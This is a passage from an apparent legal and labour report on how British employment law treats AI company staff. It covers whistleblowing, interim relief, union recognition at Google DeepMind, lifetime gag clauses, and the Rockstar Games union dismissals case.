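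Union representatives have more freedom to use confidential material. Manchester's tram company, Metrolink, dismissed a representative for breach of confidence after he used a leaked photograph of a manager's diary to challenge a reorganisation. In *Morris v Metrolink* (2018) the Court of Appeal ruled the dismissal automatically unfair, holding that representatives keep their protection unless their conduct is wholly unreasonable, extraneous or malicious. The organiser in the US case *St. Anthony* lost, though on worse facts. A British company could not defeat a representative's claim just by showing that they had handled a confidential document, although representatives have no general right to leak.

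### Interim relief

Tribunal claims can take a year or more to reach a full hearing. Some dismissed employees can ask for interim relief, an order that continues their contract until then. It is available to employees who claim they were dismissed for whistleblowing or union activity, and to designated safety staff and safety representatives. Other employees who raise a danger at work cannot get it under section 100, and it is not available for claims based only on discrimination or ordinary unfair dismissal.

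An employee must apply within seven days of the end of employment, so a researcher who takes two weeks to find a lawyer will be too late. In a union case, an authorised official must also sign a certificate within the same seven days, confirming that the employee is a member and that there appear to be reasonable grounds for the claim.

The tribunal then holds a short hearing, usually without full evidence, and decides whether the claim is "likely" to succeed. Judges have set a high standard for this. *Taplin v Shippam* (1978) defined "likely" as a "pretty good chance", and *Ministry of Justice v Sarfraz* (2011) as significantly more than a 51% probability. In a whistleblowing case the employee must meet that standard on every element, including whether the disclosure was protected and whether it was the main reason for the dismissal. An employer can often defeat an application by giving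 a plausible account of misconduct, which puts the reason for the dismissal in real dispute. Dismissed Rockstar Games staff failed to get interim relief in early 2026.

If the employee succeeds, the tribunal asks whether the employer will take the person back. If the employer refuses, the tribunal orders it to continue pay and benefits until the case ends, but cannot force it to let the employee return to work. For a researcher on £150,000 whose hearing is 18 months away, the company would pay £225,000 in salary, and the researcher would keep the money even after losing the full hearing. The order would prevent financial hardship and give the company a strong reason to settle, but the researcher would lose access to the models and to colleagues. A company that mainly wants to remove a critic might be willing to pay.

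### What the Employment Rights Act 2025 changes

The *Employment Rights Act 2025* strengthens protection against dismissal in stages.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| **18 February 2026** | Protection against dismissal for lawful industrial action no longer runs out, usually after 12 weeks |
| **1 October 2026** | The time limit for most tribunal claims rises from three months to six |
| **30 October 2026 (planned)** | Employers may not punish lawful industrial action in ways short of dismissal |
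| **1 January 2027** | The qualifying period for ordinary unfair dismissal falls from two years to six months, and the cap on compensation goes |

The longer time limit applies to events on or after 1 October, according to CWU Eastern No5 Branch's *Changes to the Employment Rights Act* (2026). The longer limit does not extend the seven-day deadline for interim relief.

The shorter qualifying period matters in AI, where many staff have joined recently. About 6.3 million employees in Britain have been in their jobs for between six months and two years, according to a government *Factsheet* on unfair dismissal. The law firm HSF Kramer explains that the date the job ends determines which period applies. A researcher hired in March 2025 and dismissed without notice on 10 December 2026 would have no ordinary unfair dismissal claim. If the company instead gave her notice that ran out on 10 January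 2027, it would have to show a fair reason.

The cap on the main part of an unfair dismissal award is currently £123,543 or 52 weeks' pay, whichever is lower. Most claimants receive far less than this (the median award in 2023–24 was £6,746), but well-paid researchers could easily reach the cap. A researcher who lost £300,000 in salary and shares could recover less than half of it under the cap, but potentially all of it if dismissed in January 2027, when the cap will no longer apply. Union organisers gain more from the cap's removal than whistleblowers do, because dismissals for whistleblowing and health and safety are already exempt, while dismissals for union activity are not.

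Fiona Mercer, a care worker and union representative, was planning strikes when her employer suspended her. In April 2024 the Supreme Court held that British law protected strikers from dismissal but not from lesser punishments, and that this breached their human rights. The 2025 Act creates a right against such punishment, and in June 2026 the government decided to ban every form of it, the law firm Blake Morgan reports.

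### Strikes over military contracts or model releases

Strikers get this protection only if their action is lawful. The union must hold a ballot and give notice, and the action must further a "trade dispute". Section 244 of the 1992 Act defines that as a dispute between workers and their own employer that relates wholly or mainly to listed subjects, including:

- terms and conditions of employment
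- the physical conditions of work
- hiring, dismissal and discipline
- how work is divided among staff
- union membership and recognition.

If the dispute falls outside the list, the employer can sue the union and ask a court to stop the strike. Employees who strike anyway generally cannot claim unfair dismissal unless the employer singles some of them out. If their union has not endorsed the strike, they usually cannot claim even then.

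In *BBC v Hearn* (1977), a broadcasting union threatened to stop the transmission of the FA Cup Final to South Africa in protest at apartheid. The Court of Appeal ruled that this was not a trade dispute. A strike to make Google cancel a contract with the Israeli or American military, or to stop the release of a dangerous model, looks very similar, because in each case the staff object to what the company does with its product.

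Lord Denning, one of the judges, suggested that the union could have asked for a contract term saying that staff need not work on broadcasts to South Africa, and that a dispute over that demand might have qualified. AI staff could similarly demand the right to refuse military projects without penalty. But in *Universe Tankships* (1982), Lord Cross said that a union cannot make an unrelated dispute qualify merely by insisting that the employer write the union's demand into employment contracts. The D.C. Circuit gave a similar warning in the American case about newspaper staff.

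A later ruling helps unions whose members would themselves have to do the work they object to. In *P v NASUWT* (2003), teachers refused to teach a disruptive pupil whom their school had taken back. The House of Lords held that this was a trade dispute because it was about what the school could require them to do in their jobs. By that reasoning, engineers assigned to a weapons project could probably strike for the right to decline it. Colleagues who would never work on the project would have a weaker case, and a demand that Google drop the contract would be weaker still.

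Safety testers are in a better position than opponents of a military contract. If they strike for six weeks of testing time instead of one, and for a promise that nobody will face discipline for refusing to sign off, the dispute is about workload and duties. Such a strike could delay a release as effectively as a strike against the release itself. The union's letters and ballot paper would have to show that working conditions were the main issue and not a pretext.

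The dispute must also be with the workers' own employer. If a British subsidiary employs the staff but its American parent signed the contract, the company could argue that the dispute is really with the parent. A demand about the staff's own duties would mostly avoid this problem, because the subsidiary can decide what work to give them.

### The former Google DeepMind engineer's claim

The engineer, who has not made his name public, used internal forums, emails and flyers to question Google's support for the Israeli military. *Google facing court for retaliation against Gaza whistleblower*, a statement by Foxglove, the campaign group that supports him, says he also helped organise a petition, signed by several hundred colleagues, for Google to restore its pledge on weapons and surveillance. Human resources staff then called him to meetings. He says they gave him the strong impression that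 the company discouraged criticism of the pledge's removal, or any communication linking Google UK to the war in Gaza. He then distributed more flyers and posters.

Foxglove says Google dismissed him in October 2025, while Computer Weekly's *Google AI engineer claims dismissal for opposing tech sales to Israel* dates the dismissal to September. Google says he resigned. A spokesperson told Computer Weekly that his account "does not accurately reflect the facts" and that Google would not dismiss anyone for sharing opinions in line with its policies.

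If Google is right, he can claim unfair dismissal only by showing that he resigned because the company had seriously broken his contract, for instance by trying to silence him unlawfully. His other claims, for whistleblowing detriment and belief discrimination, do not depend on a dismissal, because they could rest on the meetings alone. No hearing or ruling appears to have been reported.

**Did the leaflets reach a permitted recipient?** Colleagues are not the employer, so a leaflet handed to a fellow engineer does not automatically count as a disclosure to Google. The engineer could more easily argue that his emails and meetings were disclosures to Google, if he gave managers or human resources staff the same information there. Once he had told Google, he could defend the leaflets as a later disclosure to "anyone else". He would have to show that he reasonably believed them to be substantially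 true, wanted no personal gain and acted reasonably. Choosing colleagues instead of the press should help him show that he acted reasonably. He could also argue that he did not need to tell Google first because complicity in genocide is exceptionally serious.

To qualify, the leaflets must also have contained information. A flyer with facts about what Google supplies to Israel's Ministry of Defence might meet this test, but a slogan would not. Facts that many colleagues had already read in the news can still count, because the Act covers drawing someone's attention to what they already know.

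**What failure did he disclose?** According to Foxglove, he says he warned that Google was failing in a legal obligation to prevent genocide. The Genocide Convention places that duty on states, so Google can dispute that it binds a company. Under *Babula*, he may not have to win that argument if his belief was reasonable. He might do better to rely on danger to life, which requires no breach of law and covers people in Gaza as well as in Britain. He would still need facts that connected Google's services to the danger. Google has said that its Israeli contract is "not directed at highly sensitive or classified military workloads". Breese quotes this statement alongside reports that suggest otherwise.

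Google could argue, as the bank did in *Kong*, that any dismissal was for the way he campaigned, such as ignoring instructions about posters. He could reply that instructions not to mention Gaza were aimed at the message itself. Which argument succeeds may depend on whether Google tolerated flyers and posters on other subjects.

The discrimination claim could succeed even if the whistleblowing claim fails. The Equality Act 2010 protects philosophical beliefs that are serious, coherent and worthy of respect in a democratic society, and in *Grainger v Nicholson* (2009) the Employment Appeal Tribunal held that a belief in man-made climate change could qualify. The engineer relies on a belief that no one should be complicit in war crimes. If a tribunal accepts that this belief is protected, the most important precedent may be *Higgs v Farmor's School* (2025), in which the Court of Appeal ruled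 that an employer who dismisses someone for expressing a protected belief in an objectionable way must show that dismissal was proportionate. A belief that advanced AI threatens humanity might also qualify. That would give safety researchers a claim that does not depend on disclosing anything, though they would still have to show that the company acted because of the belief.

The petition probably adds little to his legal case. He and several hundred colleagues acted together, but apparently not through a union, so section 152 would not cover the petition.

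### The eight researchers in Britain

British law would treat the eight researchers' letter about testing time in almost the opposite way from American law. The version about danger to the public, which is the weaker one under Section 7, could be a protected disclosure in Britain if it gives specific facts. The researchers would not need to add a paragraph about their own workload.

If the researchers write only about their workload, a British tribunal might treat their letter as a private employment matter, not one of public interest. The number of people affected can change that. In *Chesterton Global v Nurmohamed* (2017), the Court of Appeal allowed a complaint about the commission of some 100 managers at an estate agency to count as in the public interest. With only eight people affected, the researchers would find it harder to get protection, unless exhaustion was damaging their health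 or they had written through their union. From January 2027, those with six months' service could at least make the company show a fair reason for dismissing them.

Each of the eight would also need to bring an individual claim in Britain. A tribunal would consider what each person disclosed and believed, and why the company dismissed them. A signatory who had read the test results would have a stronger claim than one who signed out of loyalty, and a colleague who collected signatures without disclosing anything might have no whistleblowing claim. Under Section 7, collecting those signatures is a textbook example of concerted activity. To get similar protection in Britain, the colleague would need to collect them on behalf of a union, outside working hours, and have the union send the letter in its own name.

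## Google DeepMind staff seek union recognition and an end to lifetime gag clauses

Staff at Google DeepMind's London office want Google to recognise two unions, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite, to bargain on their behalf. Most of their demands concern military and surveillance uses of AI, but British law can make Google bargain only over pay, hours and holiday. A protest in autumn 2026 against a contract clause that imposes a lifetime ban on criticising the company brought quicker results, before any union had won recognition.

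### From the members' vote to the CAC

Both unions were organising at Google before the DeepMind campaign began. Unite the Union's *Campaign for union recognition at Google launched* appealed to Google staff across the UK and gave ordinary workplace reasons: the mass layoffs of 2023, repeated reorganisations, and Google's handling of pay, performance reviews and discipline. The unions had also applied earlier to the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC) about Google UK, as recorded in its *CAC Outcome* (2025).

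The 2026 campaign covers only DeepMind and grew out of different concerns. For *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, Steinhorn (2026) interviewed two organisers, who asked to remain anonymous. She writes that much of the impetus came from the Israeli military's use of Google's technology in Gaza, and that one member joined out of a wider worry that AI helps authoritarian governments. The organisers took some inspiration from a Serbian student movement that deliberately had no leader, and a campaign with no public leader is harder to weaken by dismissing one person.

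In April 2026, members of the Communication Workers Union (CWU) at DeepMind voted by 98% to seek recognition, although the CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026) dates the vote to May. The two unions sent their request on 5 May. Google DeepMind told Fortune (2026) that "there has been no vote to unionize". Both sides were right, because the people who voted had already joined a union. The 98% result is therefore little evidence of what the rest of the staff want.

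In their letter, the unions gave management ten working days to recognise them or agree to mediated talks, Computer Weekly reported. Google replied on 19 May, the tenth working day, refusing recognition but offering to meet through Acas, the state-backed conciliation service. A spokesperson told AFP that such a meeting was "a standard next step" (*Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*).

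The offer also postponed any application to the CAC. According to Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026), it started a period of 20 working days for talks, which the two sides could extend. The unions had good reason to accept, because a union that turns down a prompt offer of Acas's help cannot take its recognition request to the CAC.

Without an extension, the window would have closed in mid-June. The meetings produced no agreement, and the unions applied to the CAC on 12 November, more than six months after their request.

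### How compulsory recognition works

The rules are in Schedule A1 of the Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992, as amended by the Employment Rights Act 2025. They apply to employers with at least 21 workers.

| Step | What has to happen | At DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| **Request** | The union writes to the employer, which has 10 working days to answer | Sent 5 May, refused 19 May |
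| **Talks** | If the employer is willing to negotiate, the sides have 20 working days, or longer if they agree | No agreement |
| **Acceptance** | The CAC checks, among other things, that at least 10% of the proposed bargaining unit belong to the union | 100 members in a unit of 1,000, or 120 in one of 1,200 |
| **Bargaining unit** | The sides have 20 working days to agree whom the union would represent, and otherwise the CAC decides | Reports put the unit at about 1,000 or 1,200 |
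| **Majority support** | If most of the unit are union members, the CAC can order recognition without a ballot. Otherwise it holds one | 501 or 601 members |
| **Ballot** | More people must vote for recognition than against it | No confirmed date |
| **Bargaining method** | The sides have 30 working days to agree how they will negotiate, and otherwise either can ask the CAC to step in | Not reached |

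Under the 2025 Act, a union no longer has to show at the acceptance stage that most of the unit would probably support recognition. To win a ballot, it now needs only a majority of those voting, whereas before it also needed the votes of at least 40% of the whole unit. If 600 people in a unit of 1,200 vote, the union now needs 301 votes instead of 480 (80% of those cast). The Act also lets ministers lower the 10% membership requirement to as little as 2%.

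The organisers hope that more than half of the office will vote, although the law sets no minimum turnout. A union that won by 150 votes to 140 would have the same legal rights as one that won by 600 to 200, but Google would have much less reason to fear a strike by the first.

Staff can support recognition without telling Google. The ballot is secret, and Unite the Union promises in its *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK*, part of the wider campaign, that only the CAC or Acas will see signatories' names.

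**Has the CAC ordered a ballot?** Steinhorn wrote on 1 December that DeepMind's staff would be voting soon, but the CAC does not appear to have confirmed this. On the usual timetable, a vote in 2026 is unlikely unless the two sides quickly agree on the bargaining unit. The CAC normally has ten working days to decide whether to accept an application, which would have run until 26 November. The two sides would then have 20 working days to negotiate the unit, until 24 December.

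The CAC can also extend these periods, and it often takes longer. In a case about medical practices in north-east Scotland, the first step alone took eleven weeks, from two unions' application on 29 April 2026 to the Central Arbitration Committee's *Acceptance Decision* (2026), dated 15 July. The CWU's application to represent staff at an Apple shop in Cambridge took more than a year, from 15 May 2025 to 1 June 2026, and ended with the Central Arbitration Committee's *Recognition Decision* (2026) that the union was not entitled to recognition.

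Most applications get past the first stage, according to the Central Arbitration Committee's *2025/26 Annual Report* (2026). The government's *CAC Expanded to Support Employment Rights Act Changes* (2026) announced that the CAC recruited 23 new members in July 2026 to handle work created by the 2025 Act, which may shorten the wait. If the DeepMind unions lose a ballot, they generally cannot apply again for substantially the same unit for three years, so they also have reasons not to hurry.

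### Who belongs in the unit

An employer and a union can reach deadlock over the bargaining unit, as has happened at the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit behind Wikipedia. Its UK staff formally work for Safeguard, a company that employs people on other organisations' behalf. They are organising through United Tech and Allied Workers, the CWU branch that also represents members at DeepMind.

According to Wiki Workers United's *UK bargaining unit scope negotiation goes to arbitration* (2026), the staff's union and Safeguard could not agree on whether the bargaining unit should include managers. On 15 October Safeguard emailed the staff its account of the talks, which the union called "incomplete and misleading". The CAC scheduled a hearing for 29 October and expected to decide by 20 November. The hearing concerned only who would be in the unit, and whether the union would win recognition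 was to be decided later.

The same argument could arise at DeepMind, because many senior researchers there also direct other people's work. US law would exclude those who count as supervisors. British law has no such rule, and the CAC mainly considers whether a proposed unit is compatible with effective management.

Whether managers are included in the unit can decide a close ballot. Suppose 300 people in the proposed unit would vote for recognition and 250 against. If the CAC added 100 managers, of whom 20 voted in favour and 80 against, the union would lose by 330 to 320. An employer that expects its managers to oppose the union therefore has a reason to argue for a larger unit, while a union may want the managers left out.

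Fortune put the number of DeepMind staff at 1,000 in May, and Steinhorn put it at 1,200 in December. The office may have grown in between, or someone may have rounded the number.

### Google lets a different union in

At the end of October 2026, British unions gained a right to seek access to workplaces. A union can ask to meet, recruit and organise staff, including non-members, in person or through the employer's digital channels. It may not use this access to organise industrial action. If the union and employer cannot agree on terms, the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC) can set them, and it can fine an employer that breaks them. Access disputes now have their own heading in the committee's *CAC outcomes*.

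Before the new law, a union could hand out leaflets on the pavement or write to workers online, but it had no general right to enter the workplace, and employers did not have to give it access to staff until the CAC had ordered a recognition ballot. Telecompaper's *Google signs worker access agreement with UK union Prospect* therefore overstates the change when it describes the law as letting unions communicate with non-members for the first time.

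Within days, Google made its first known agreement under the new rules with Prospect, a union for engineers, scientists and other specialists. The agreement allows Prospect to speak to Google's employees across the UK about the benefits of joining a union, according to Kelly (2026), in *Prospect union secures access agreement with Google in latest big tech win*. Stan (2026), in *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*, reports that this includes recruiting at the company's offices in King's Cross, London.

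Access gives the union much less than recognition would, because Google does not have to bargain with Prospect over anything. The company gave up little by agreeing to terms, since the CAC could have imposed some anyway. The deal is still useful to staff who want to hear about unions without finding an organiser first.

It could also complicate the campaign at DeepMind, because Prospect is not one of the two unions that applied for recognition. A researcher who joins only Prospect doesn't count towards the membership that the CWU and Unite need, but could still vote for them in a ballot. If Google had gone further and voluntarily recognised Prospect for some of the same staff before November, the CAC would generally have had to reject the other unions' application. There is no sign that Google considered this.

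### Pay, hours and holiday

The DeepMind employees Steinhorn interviewed said managers first opposed the union by suggesting that unions were undemocratic, which persuaded few people. The employees said managers now argue that a recognised union could negotiate over matters such as hours and holiday, but not over which contracts the company takes or which technologies its staff work on.

The second argument is correct about what the CAC can compel. Schedule A1 defines collective bargaining as negotiation about pay, hours and holidays unless the two sides agree on a different list. In their Google petition, the unions seek recognition on exactly those three subjects, and Unite's list of common questions includes whether that is "too limiting".

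The staff's main demands fall outside the list.

| Demand | Could the CAC make Google negotiate? | How staff could win it |
|---|---|---|
| **Better pay, hours or holiday** | Yes | Bargaining under a CAC order |
| **A right to refuse projects on ethical grounds** | Probably not, except perhaps over the effect on pay | Agreement, possibly after a strike |
| **Independent ethics oversight** | No | Agreement |
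| **A pledge not to build weapons or surveillance tools** | No | Agreement |

The three compulsory subjects cover slightly more than they appear to. In *BALPA v Jet2.com* (2017), an airline refused to discuss its pilots' proposals on rosters, partly because they were unsuitable for individual employment contracts. The Court of Appeal held that the airline still had to negotiate, since rosters concerned the pilots' hours and holidays. Similarly, the eight researchers who want six weeks to test a model could make their employer discuss the evenings and weekends they work before a release, but not the release date.

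A union might also ask that nobody lose salary or a bonus for declining a military project. That is arguably a demand about pay, but Google would probably reply that it is about how managers assign work. The CAC or a court would have to decide which description fits better.

Even on the compulsory subjects, Google would only have to negotiate, and neither the CAC nor a court could decide how much it pays. If the two sides cannot agree on a method for negotiating, the CAC can impose one, with meetings and a timetable, and a court can order the company to follow it.

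The CAC could not make Google negotiate over DeepMind engineers' right to refuse their own assignments to weapons projects, but the engineers could probably strike for it, because a trade dispute can concern how work is divided among staff. Google could much more easily get a court to stop a strike for a company-wide weapons pledge.

British law presumes that a collective agreement is not legally binding unless it is in writing and states that it is binding. Without such a statement, Google could promise the unions never to develop AI for weapons and later break the promise without facing a lawsuit, much as it deleted its 2018 pledge in February 2025. It would still have to expect a dispute with the unions.

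A right to refuse projects could be more durable. Terms that suit an individual employment contract can become part of one, and Google could not then withdraw them on its own. If the company punished an engineer for refusing, she would have her own claim. If staff have to choose between the two demands, the narrower right to refuse would give them something a court could enforce.

Recognition would bring other rights that matter to people who raise concerns. A recognised union can appoint safety representatives, who may investigate hazards to staff. If the company dismisses them for doing that job, they can ask for interim relief. The union's other representatives get paid time off for their duties. Google would also have to consult the union before making 20 or more people redundant at one site within 90 days. None of these rights cover the safety of a model's users, but critics inside the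 company would have colleagues with the time and legal standing to help them.

Staff can also ask for information about the business without a union. Under regulations from 2004, 2% of a company's employees can normally ask it to set up arrangements for informing and consulting its workforce. If the two sides cannot agree on the details, fallback rules require the company to share information about how its activities are likely to develop. That subject is closer to military contracts than pay, hours and holiday are. But the company can withhold information if disclosing it would cause serious harm to the business, and consultation gives staff no veto. If Google already has a valid arrangement of this kind, a large group of employees would also have to support the request. Unite's campaign page mentions an existing "Googler Forum", which might qualify.

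### Sofia Liguori and the lifetime clause

Sofia Liguori joined Google DeepMind as a research engineer in May 2023 and worked on using AI to make electricity grids more efficient. She told Breese that she knew nothing at the time about Project Nimbus, Google and Amazon's cloud contract with the Israeli government. She learned more about it during maternity leave.

After returning in August 2025, she wrote to her immediate colleagues to ask how their team could work on "AI for good" without discussing the contract. A senior manager refused her request to raise it in a team meeting. She then posted links to news articles in internal channels. According to Liguori, Google deleted those containing the word "genocide" under a rule against aggressive language.

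Liguori also supported the union and signed a petition with more than 600 colleagues against Google's classified contract with the Pentagon. Google signed the contract in April 2026. Liguori stopped working, using sick leave and holiday, and officially resigned on 20 October. She published an open letter and gave interviews, although her employment contract forbade her to disparage the company for the rest of her life.

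Her criticism was mostly ethical. In Ette Media's *'Public still unaware of Google’s complicity'* (2026), she argues that the greatest danger from AI may come when it works exactly as its makers intended. She says Google's own staff and an outside consultancy both warned the company that Nimbus could contribute to human rights abuses, and that the recommendation was to leave AI tools out of the contract. She also objects that companies are handing over the technology without safeguards and giving up the ability to monitor its use.

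Liguori had been prepared to lose her job over her activism, but she told Breese that the risk of "being sued by Google is different". British law already voids a gag clause where it would block a protected disclosure. But a former employee cannot be sure before speaking that a tribunal or court would find that a statement qualifies, and statements about lawful military contracts are a hard case. Litigating the question against one of the world's richest companies would also be expensive.

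Two DeepMind researchers resigned in October over the company's military work, and their colleagues in Britain then checked their own contracts for the same lifetime gag clause, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026). Dozens of them discussed it in a group set up for the purpose. Some compared it to Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, according to InternetUA, a Ukrainian site summarising a Washington Post article. One employee told the newspaper that people often learn about the harms of AI only because insiders speak up. Another thought the clause was mainly meant to intimidate staff, whether or not Google could enforce it.

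Google's response differed for three groups:

- New employees get contracts without restrictions on what they say after leaving.
- Former employees still have the clause in their old contracts, but an executive told UK staff in early November that Google would not enforce it against people who criticise the company after they leave.
- Current employees' contracts had not changed by 5 November. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026) reports that researchers wanted the old agreements rewritten too, and by 1 December Google was looking at doing so, according to Steinhorn.

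The second concession is weaker than the first. An English court would probably not let Google sue someone who had already spoken out in reliance on its promise not to enforce the contract. But a company can sometimes withdraw such a promise if it gives reasonable notice, so a researcher who plans to leave in 2030 cannot know what Google's policy will be then. Rewriting the contracts would remove that doubt.

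The announced changes also concern what people say after they leave. A current employee who criticises Google in public still risks dismissal and would have to rely on whistleblowing law, union protection or ordinary unfair dismissal law. A promise about criticism does not release anyone from a duty of confidentiality, so a former researcher may now be able to say that Google's testing was careless, but not necessarily publish the test results.

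### Was it one person or the group?

Google made its promise about two weeks after Liguori resigned. The clause had been in her contract since 2023, and neither the petition against the Pentagon deal nor the union's request for recognition had led the company to drop it. Steinhorn credits Liguori's public campaign for the promise. Liguori showed outsiders what the contract said. She also broke the clause openly, so Google had to choose between suing a new mother over her views on Gaza and letting her speak. A group inside Google would have found both steps hard to take.

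Liguori's colleagues probably affected how much Google conceded. The company made a general promise to its UK staff and changed its contracts for future hires, though it could have avoided a fight with Liguori by quietly leaving her alone. This suggests that it was also worried about the mood of its workforce and about recruitment. Staff kept asking for changes to existing contracts after Google's first concessions.

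The union campaign may have helped as well. Google made these concessions while it was resisting recognition, and the unions applied to the CAC about a week later. The employees Steinhorn spoke to thought the bad publicity had made managers more cautious with the organisers. Google may have had other reasons for the concessions.

Treating Liguori as a lone whistleblower is also a little artificial. She had spent a year trying to persuade colleagues, signed a petition with hundreds of them and taken part in the union effort. But when a union supporter resigns in protest, the campaign loses a vote in the ballot, even though it gains a public voice.

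OpenAI retreated in much the same way over its exit agreements in 2024, and both companies gave up almost nothing by dropping the terms. Liguori told Steinhorn that she had found no other leading AI company with a clause as restrictive as DeepMind's. That would have made the clause harder to defend to people DeepMind wanted to hire.

### How much leverage scarce researchers have

Everyone Steinhorn interviewed thought DeepMind's London staff had unusual leverage. Few people can do their jobs, the company worries about losing them, and it has not laid anyone off in years. The technology also changes so quickly that a replacement may still be learning about one model when the next arrives. Liguori added that systems such as Gemini need continuous maintenance, so their developers could not withstand a strike, though she did not think one was close.

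Google's decisions on military contracts are evidence against this. More than 600 people signed the petition against the Pentagon deal, but Google went ahead. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, a former researcher describes sending a proposal to Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, who passed it to senior policy staff. Nothing came of it. Senior managers had insisted that Google would not sign the deal. Google then signed on terms the researcher considered even weaker than OpenAI's, and the researcher left.

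Petitions and individual departures did not stop the contract in these cases. The cases are weaker evidence about a strike or a mass resignation, which nobody at DeepMind has tried. Scarce workers have leverage only if their employer believes many of them will act at once, and six hundred signatures do not prove that the signers would leave.

Recruitment costs alone would not change Google's mind. If 120 people, a tenth of a 1,200-person office, resigned and each replacement cost $100,000, the figure assumed earlier for an AI researcher, replacing them would cost $12 million. Project Nimbus, which Google shares with Amazon, is worth $1.2 billion. The larger threat is that departures would delay a new model or strengthen a competitor, which could cost Google far more. The damage would depend heavily on who left, since ten people who understand how to train the next version of Gemini might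 matter more than a hundred others.

A strike in London would also leave much of DeepMind working. According to Computer Weekly, the company has about a dozen offices across North America and Europe, and the proposed bargaining unit covers only British staff. Managers could move some urgent work abroad, but not all of it, because London is one of the company's main research centres. Existing products would probably keep running for some time, since operating a model takes fewer researchers than developing the next one. A short strike might therefore do little damage, and sustaining a long one would depend on how much pay staff were willing to lose.

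The organisers think they should act soon, before companies can claim that automation has made researchers replaceable too. Union membership is rare in their profession. In the United States, 3.7% of workers in computing and mathematical jobs belong to a union, compared with about 10% of other workers, according to official figures that Steinhorn cites. High salaries and stock options have traditionally given such workers less reason to join, and shares they have not yet earned make it expensive to leave their employer.

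What the staff can win probably depends on how much Google would lose by agreeing. It would lose almost nothing by dropping the lifetime clause. A right to refuse military work would be harder to accommodate, but if only 50 people out of 1,200 used it, managers could usually assign somebody else. Giving up the Pentagon contract would mean losing a government customer and perhaps later contracts too. The staff therefore have a better chance of winning the right to refuse than of ending the contract, but Google could then continue the same projects with people who don't object.

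## Counter-campaigns and dismissals in Britain: Rockstar Games, TikTok and Amazon

On 30 October 2025 Rockstar Games, the studio that makes the Grand Theft Auto series, dismissed 31 people in Britain, all members of the same trade union. The union says Rockstar dismissed them to stop them organising. Rockstar says it dismissed them for sharing secrets about an unreleased game in an online chat. An AI developer that wanted to get rid of a group of critics would probably give a similar reason. An employment tribunal in Glasgow finished hearing the evidence in November 2026 but does not appear to have ruled yet.

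### What Rockstar's staff wrote, and who could read it

The chat took place on a Discord messaging server where members of the Independent Workers' Union of Great Britain (IWGB) talked about organising. According to Bloomberg Law's *‘Grand Theft Auto’ Studio Accused of Union Busting After Firings* (2025), the union said everyone Rockstar dismissed was in the server's chat group and either belonged to the union or was trying to organise. Lewis Silkin (2026), the law firm that represents Rockstar, counts 34 dismissals, including some in Canada.

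According to VGC's *Judge denies request from fired Rockstar employees to be paid*, Rockstar said the server's members included staff of competing studios, a games journalist and dozens of anonymous people. The company accused the employees of giving away IT security procedures and unannounced details of games, progress and timelines. The IWGB replied that the employees had communicated only in private, legally protected union channels.

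The IWGB recruits across the games industry, so it will have members who work for Rockstar's competitors. Rockstar's point about the journalist and the anonymous accounts is stronger, because people posting there could not know who was reading.

### Why the judge refused interim relief

Twenty-nine of the former employees asked for interim relief, which would have continued their pay until the full hearing. They claimed that Rockstar had dismissed them for belonging to a union, for taking part in its activities outside working hours, or because their names were on a "prohibited list" of union members and activists. Tribunals cannot extend the seven-day limit for requesting interim relief (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, 2026).

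Judge Frances Eccles refused all the applications in January 2026, about ten weeks after the dismissals. The applicants needed a "pretty good chance" of winning, and she was not persuaded that they had one.

She saw valid points on both sides. Some of the 29 had "posted very little on the Discord server", and Rockstar had dismissed people with little or no notice. But all 29 had made comments that Rockstar said broke their contracts. A handful of those dismissed did not belong to the IWGB, according to Operation Sports, while some known union supporters kept their jobs. One would expect neither if Rockstar had been choosing people for their union membership.

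Rockstar says the supporters who stayed had not leaked anything. The IWGB says Rockstar limited the dismissals so that it could stop the union and still have enough staff to finish the game. Both explanations fit the facts. A better test would be whether Rockstar looked as hard for leaks in chats unrelated to a union, and what it did about any it found.

The employees could still win the full case, but the refusal was expensive for them. On an assumed salary of £40,000, interim relief would have been worth about £42,000 to each of them by the end of the full hearing, or £1.2 million for all 29. The law firm Penningtons points out in *Interim relief* that even a failed application burdens the employer, which has to prepare its defence within weeks.

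Meanwhile, more than 200 staff had signed letters to management demanding that the 31 be reinstated, according to IWGB Game Workers Union's *Rockstar Games workers launch bid for IWGB Union recognition*, and the dismissed employees had protested outside the Edinburgh office. In December Keir Starmer, then prime minister, called the case "deeply concerning", as quoted in TechRadar's *New ruling in Rockstar Games legal battle*. Rockstar did not reinstate them, but it is not known to have punished anyone for signing the letters.

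### The informant and the timing

Rockstar next tried to have the blacklisting claims thrown out before the full hearing. The House of Commons Library, quoted in Novara Media's *GTA 6 Developer Rockstar Faces Trial Over Union-Busting Allegations* (2026), defines blacklisting as compiling or exchanging information about workers' union membership in order to discriminate against them. In June 2026 the tribunal let the claims go ahead. The decision established only that the claims deserved a hearing, though the union called it a major blow to Rockstar.

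In the autumn, it emerged that Rockstar had an informant in the Discord server, which was relevant to the blacklisting claims. For more than two years a junior employee, known in the case as "AB", had sent screenshots of union activity to Charlie Kinloch, an HR director who also co-managed the studio in Lincoln. *Rockstar HR Questioned Over Discord 'Mole'* (Gach, 2026) reports Kinloch's cross-examination in October. The employees' lawyer put it to him that he had known about some of the posts since March and June 2025, and asked why he had not investigated them then if they were serious.

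Kinloch answered that the posts mattered more by October because Rockstar was about to make an important announcement, although he said he learned this only later. Days after the dismissals, Rockstar delayed Grand Theft Auto VI from May to November 2026. In that setting, he said, even "discussions about working hours, and crunch" (long overtime before a release) were very significant. A single comment could have shown outsiders how the game was going.

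His answer explains why a leak would have hurt Rockstar more in October than in March. It explains less well why Rockstar needed to dismiss people when it could have told them in the spring to stop posting. It also comes close to making the union's case, because unions exist to discuss working hours and overtime.

The former employees suggest another reason for the timing. They say the screenshots showed that the union was 12 members short of the 10% of the workforce it needed to apply to the CAC for compulsory recognition. Kinloch denies having known about people's union status or having had any interest in it.

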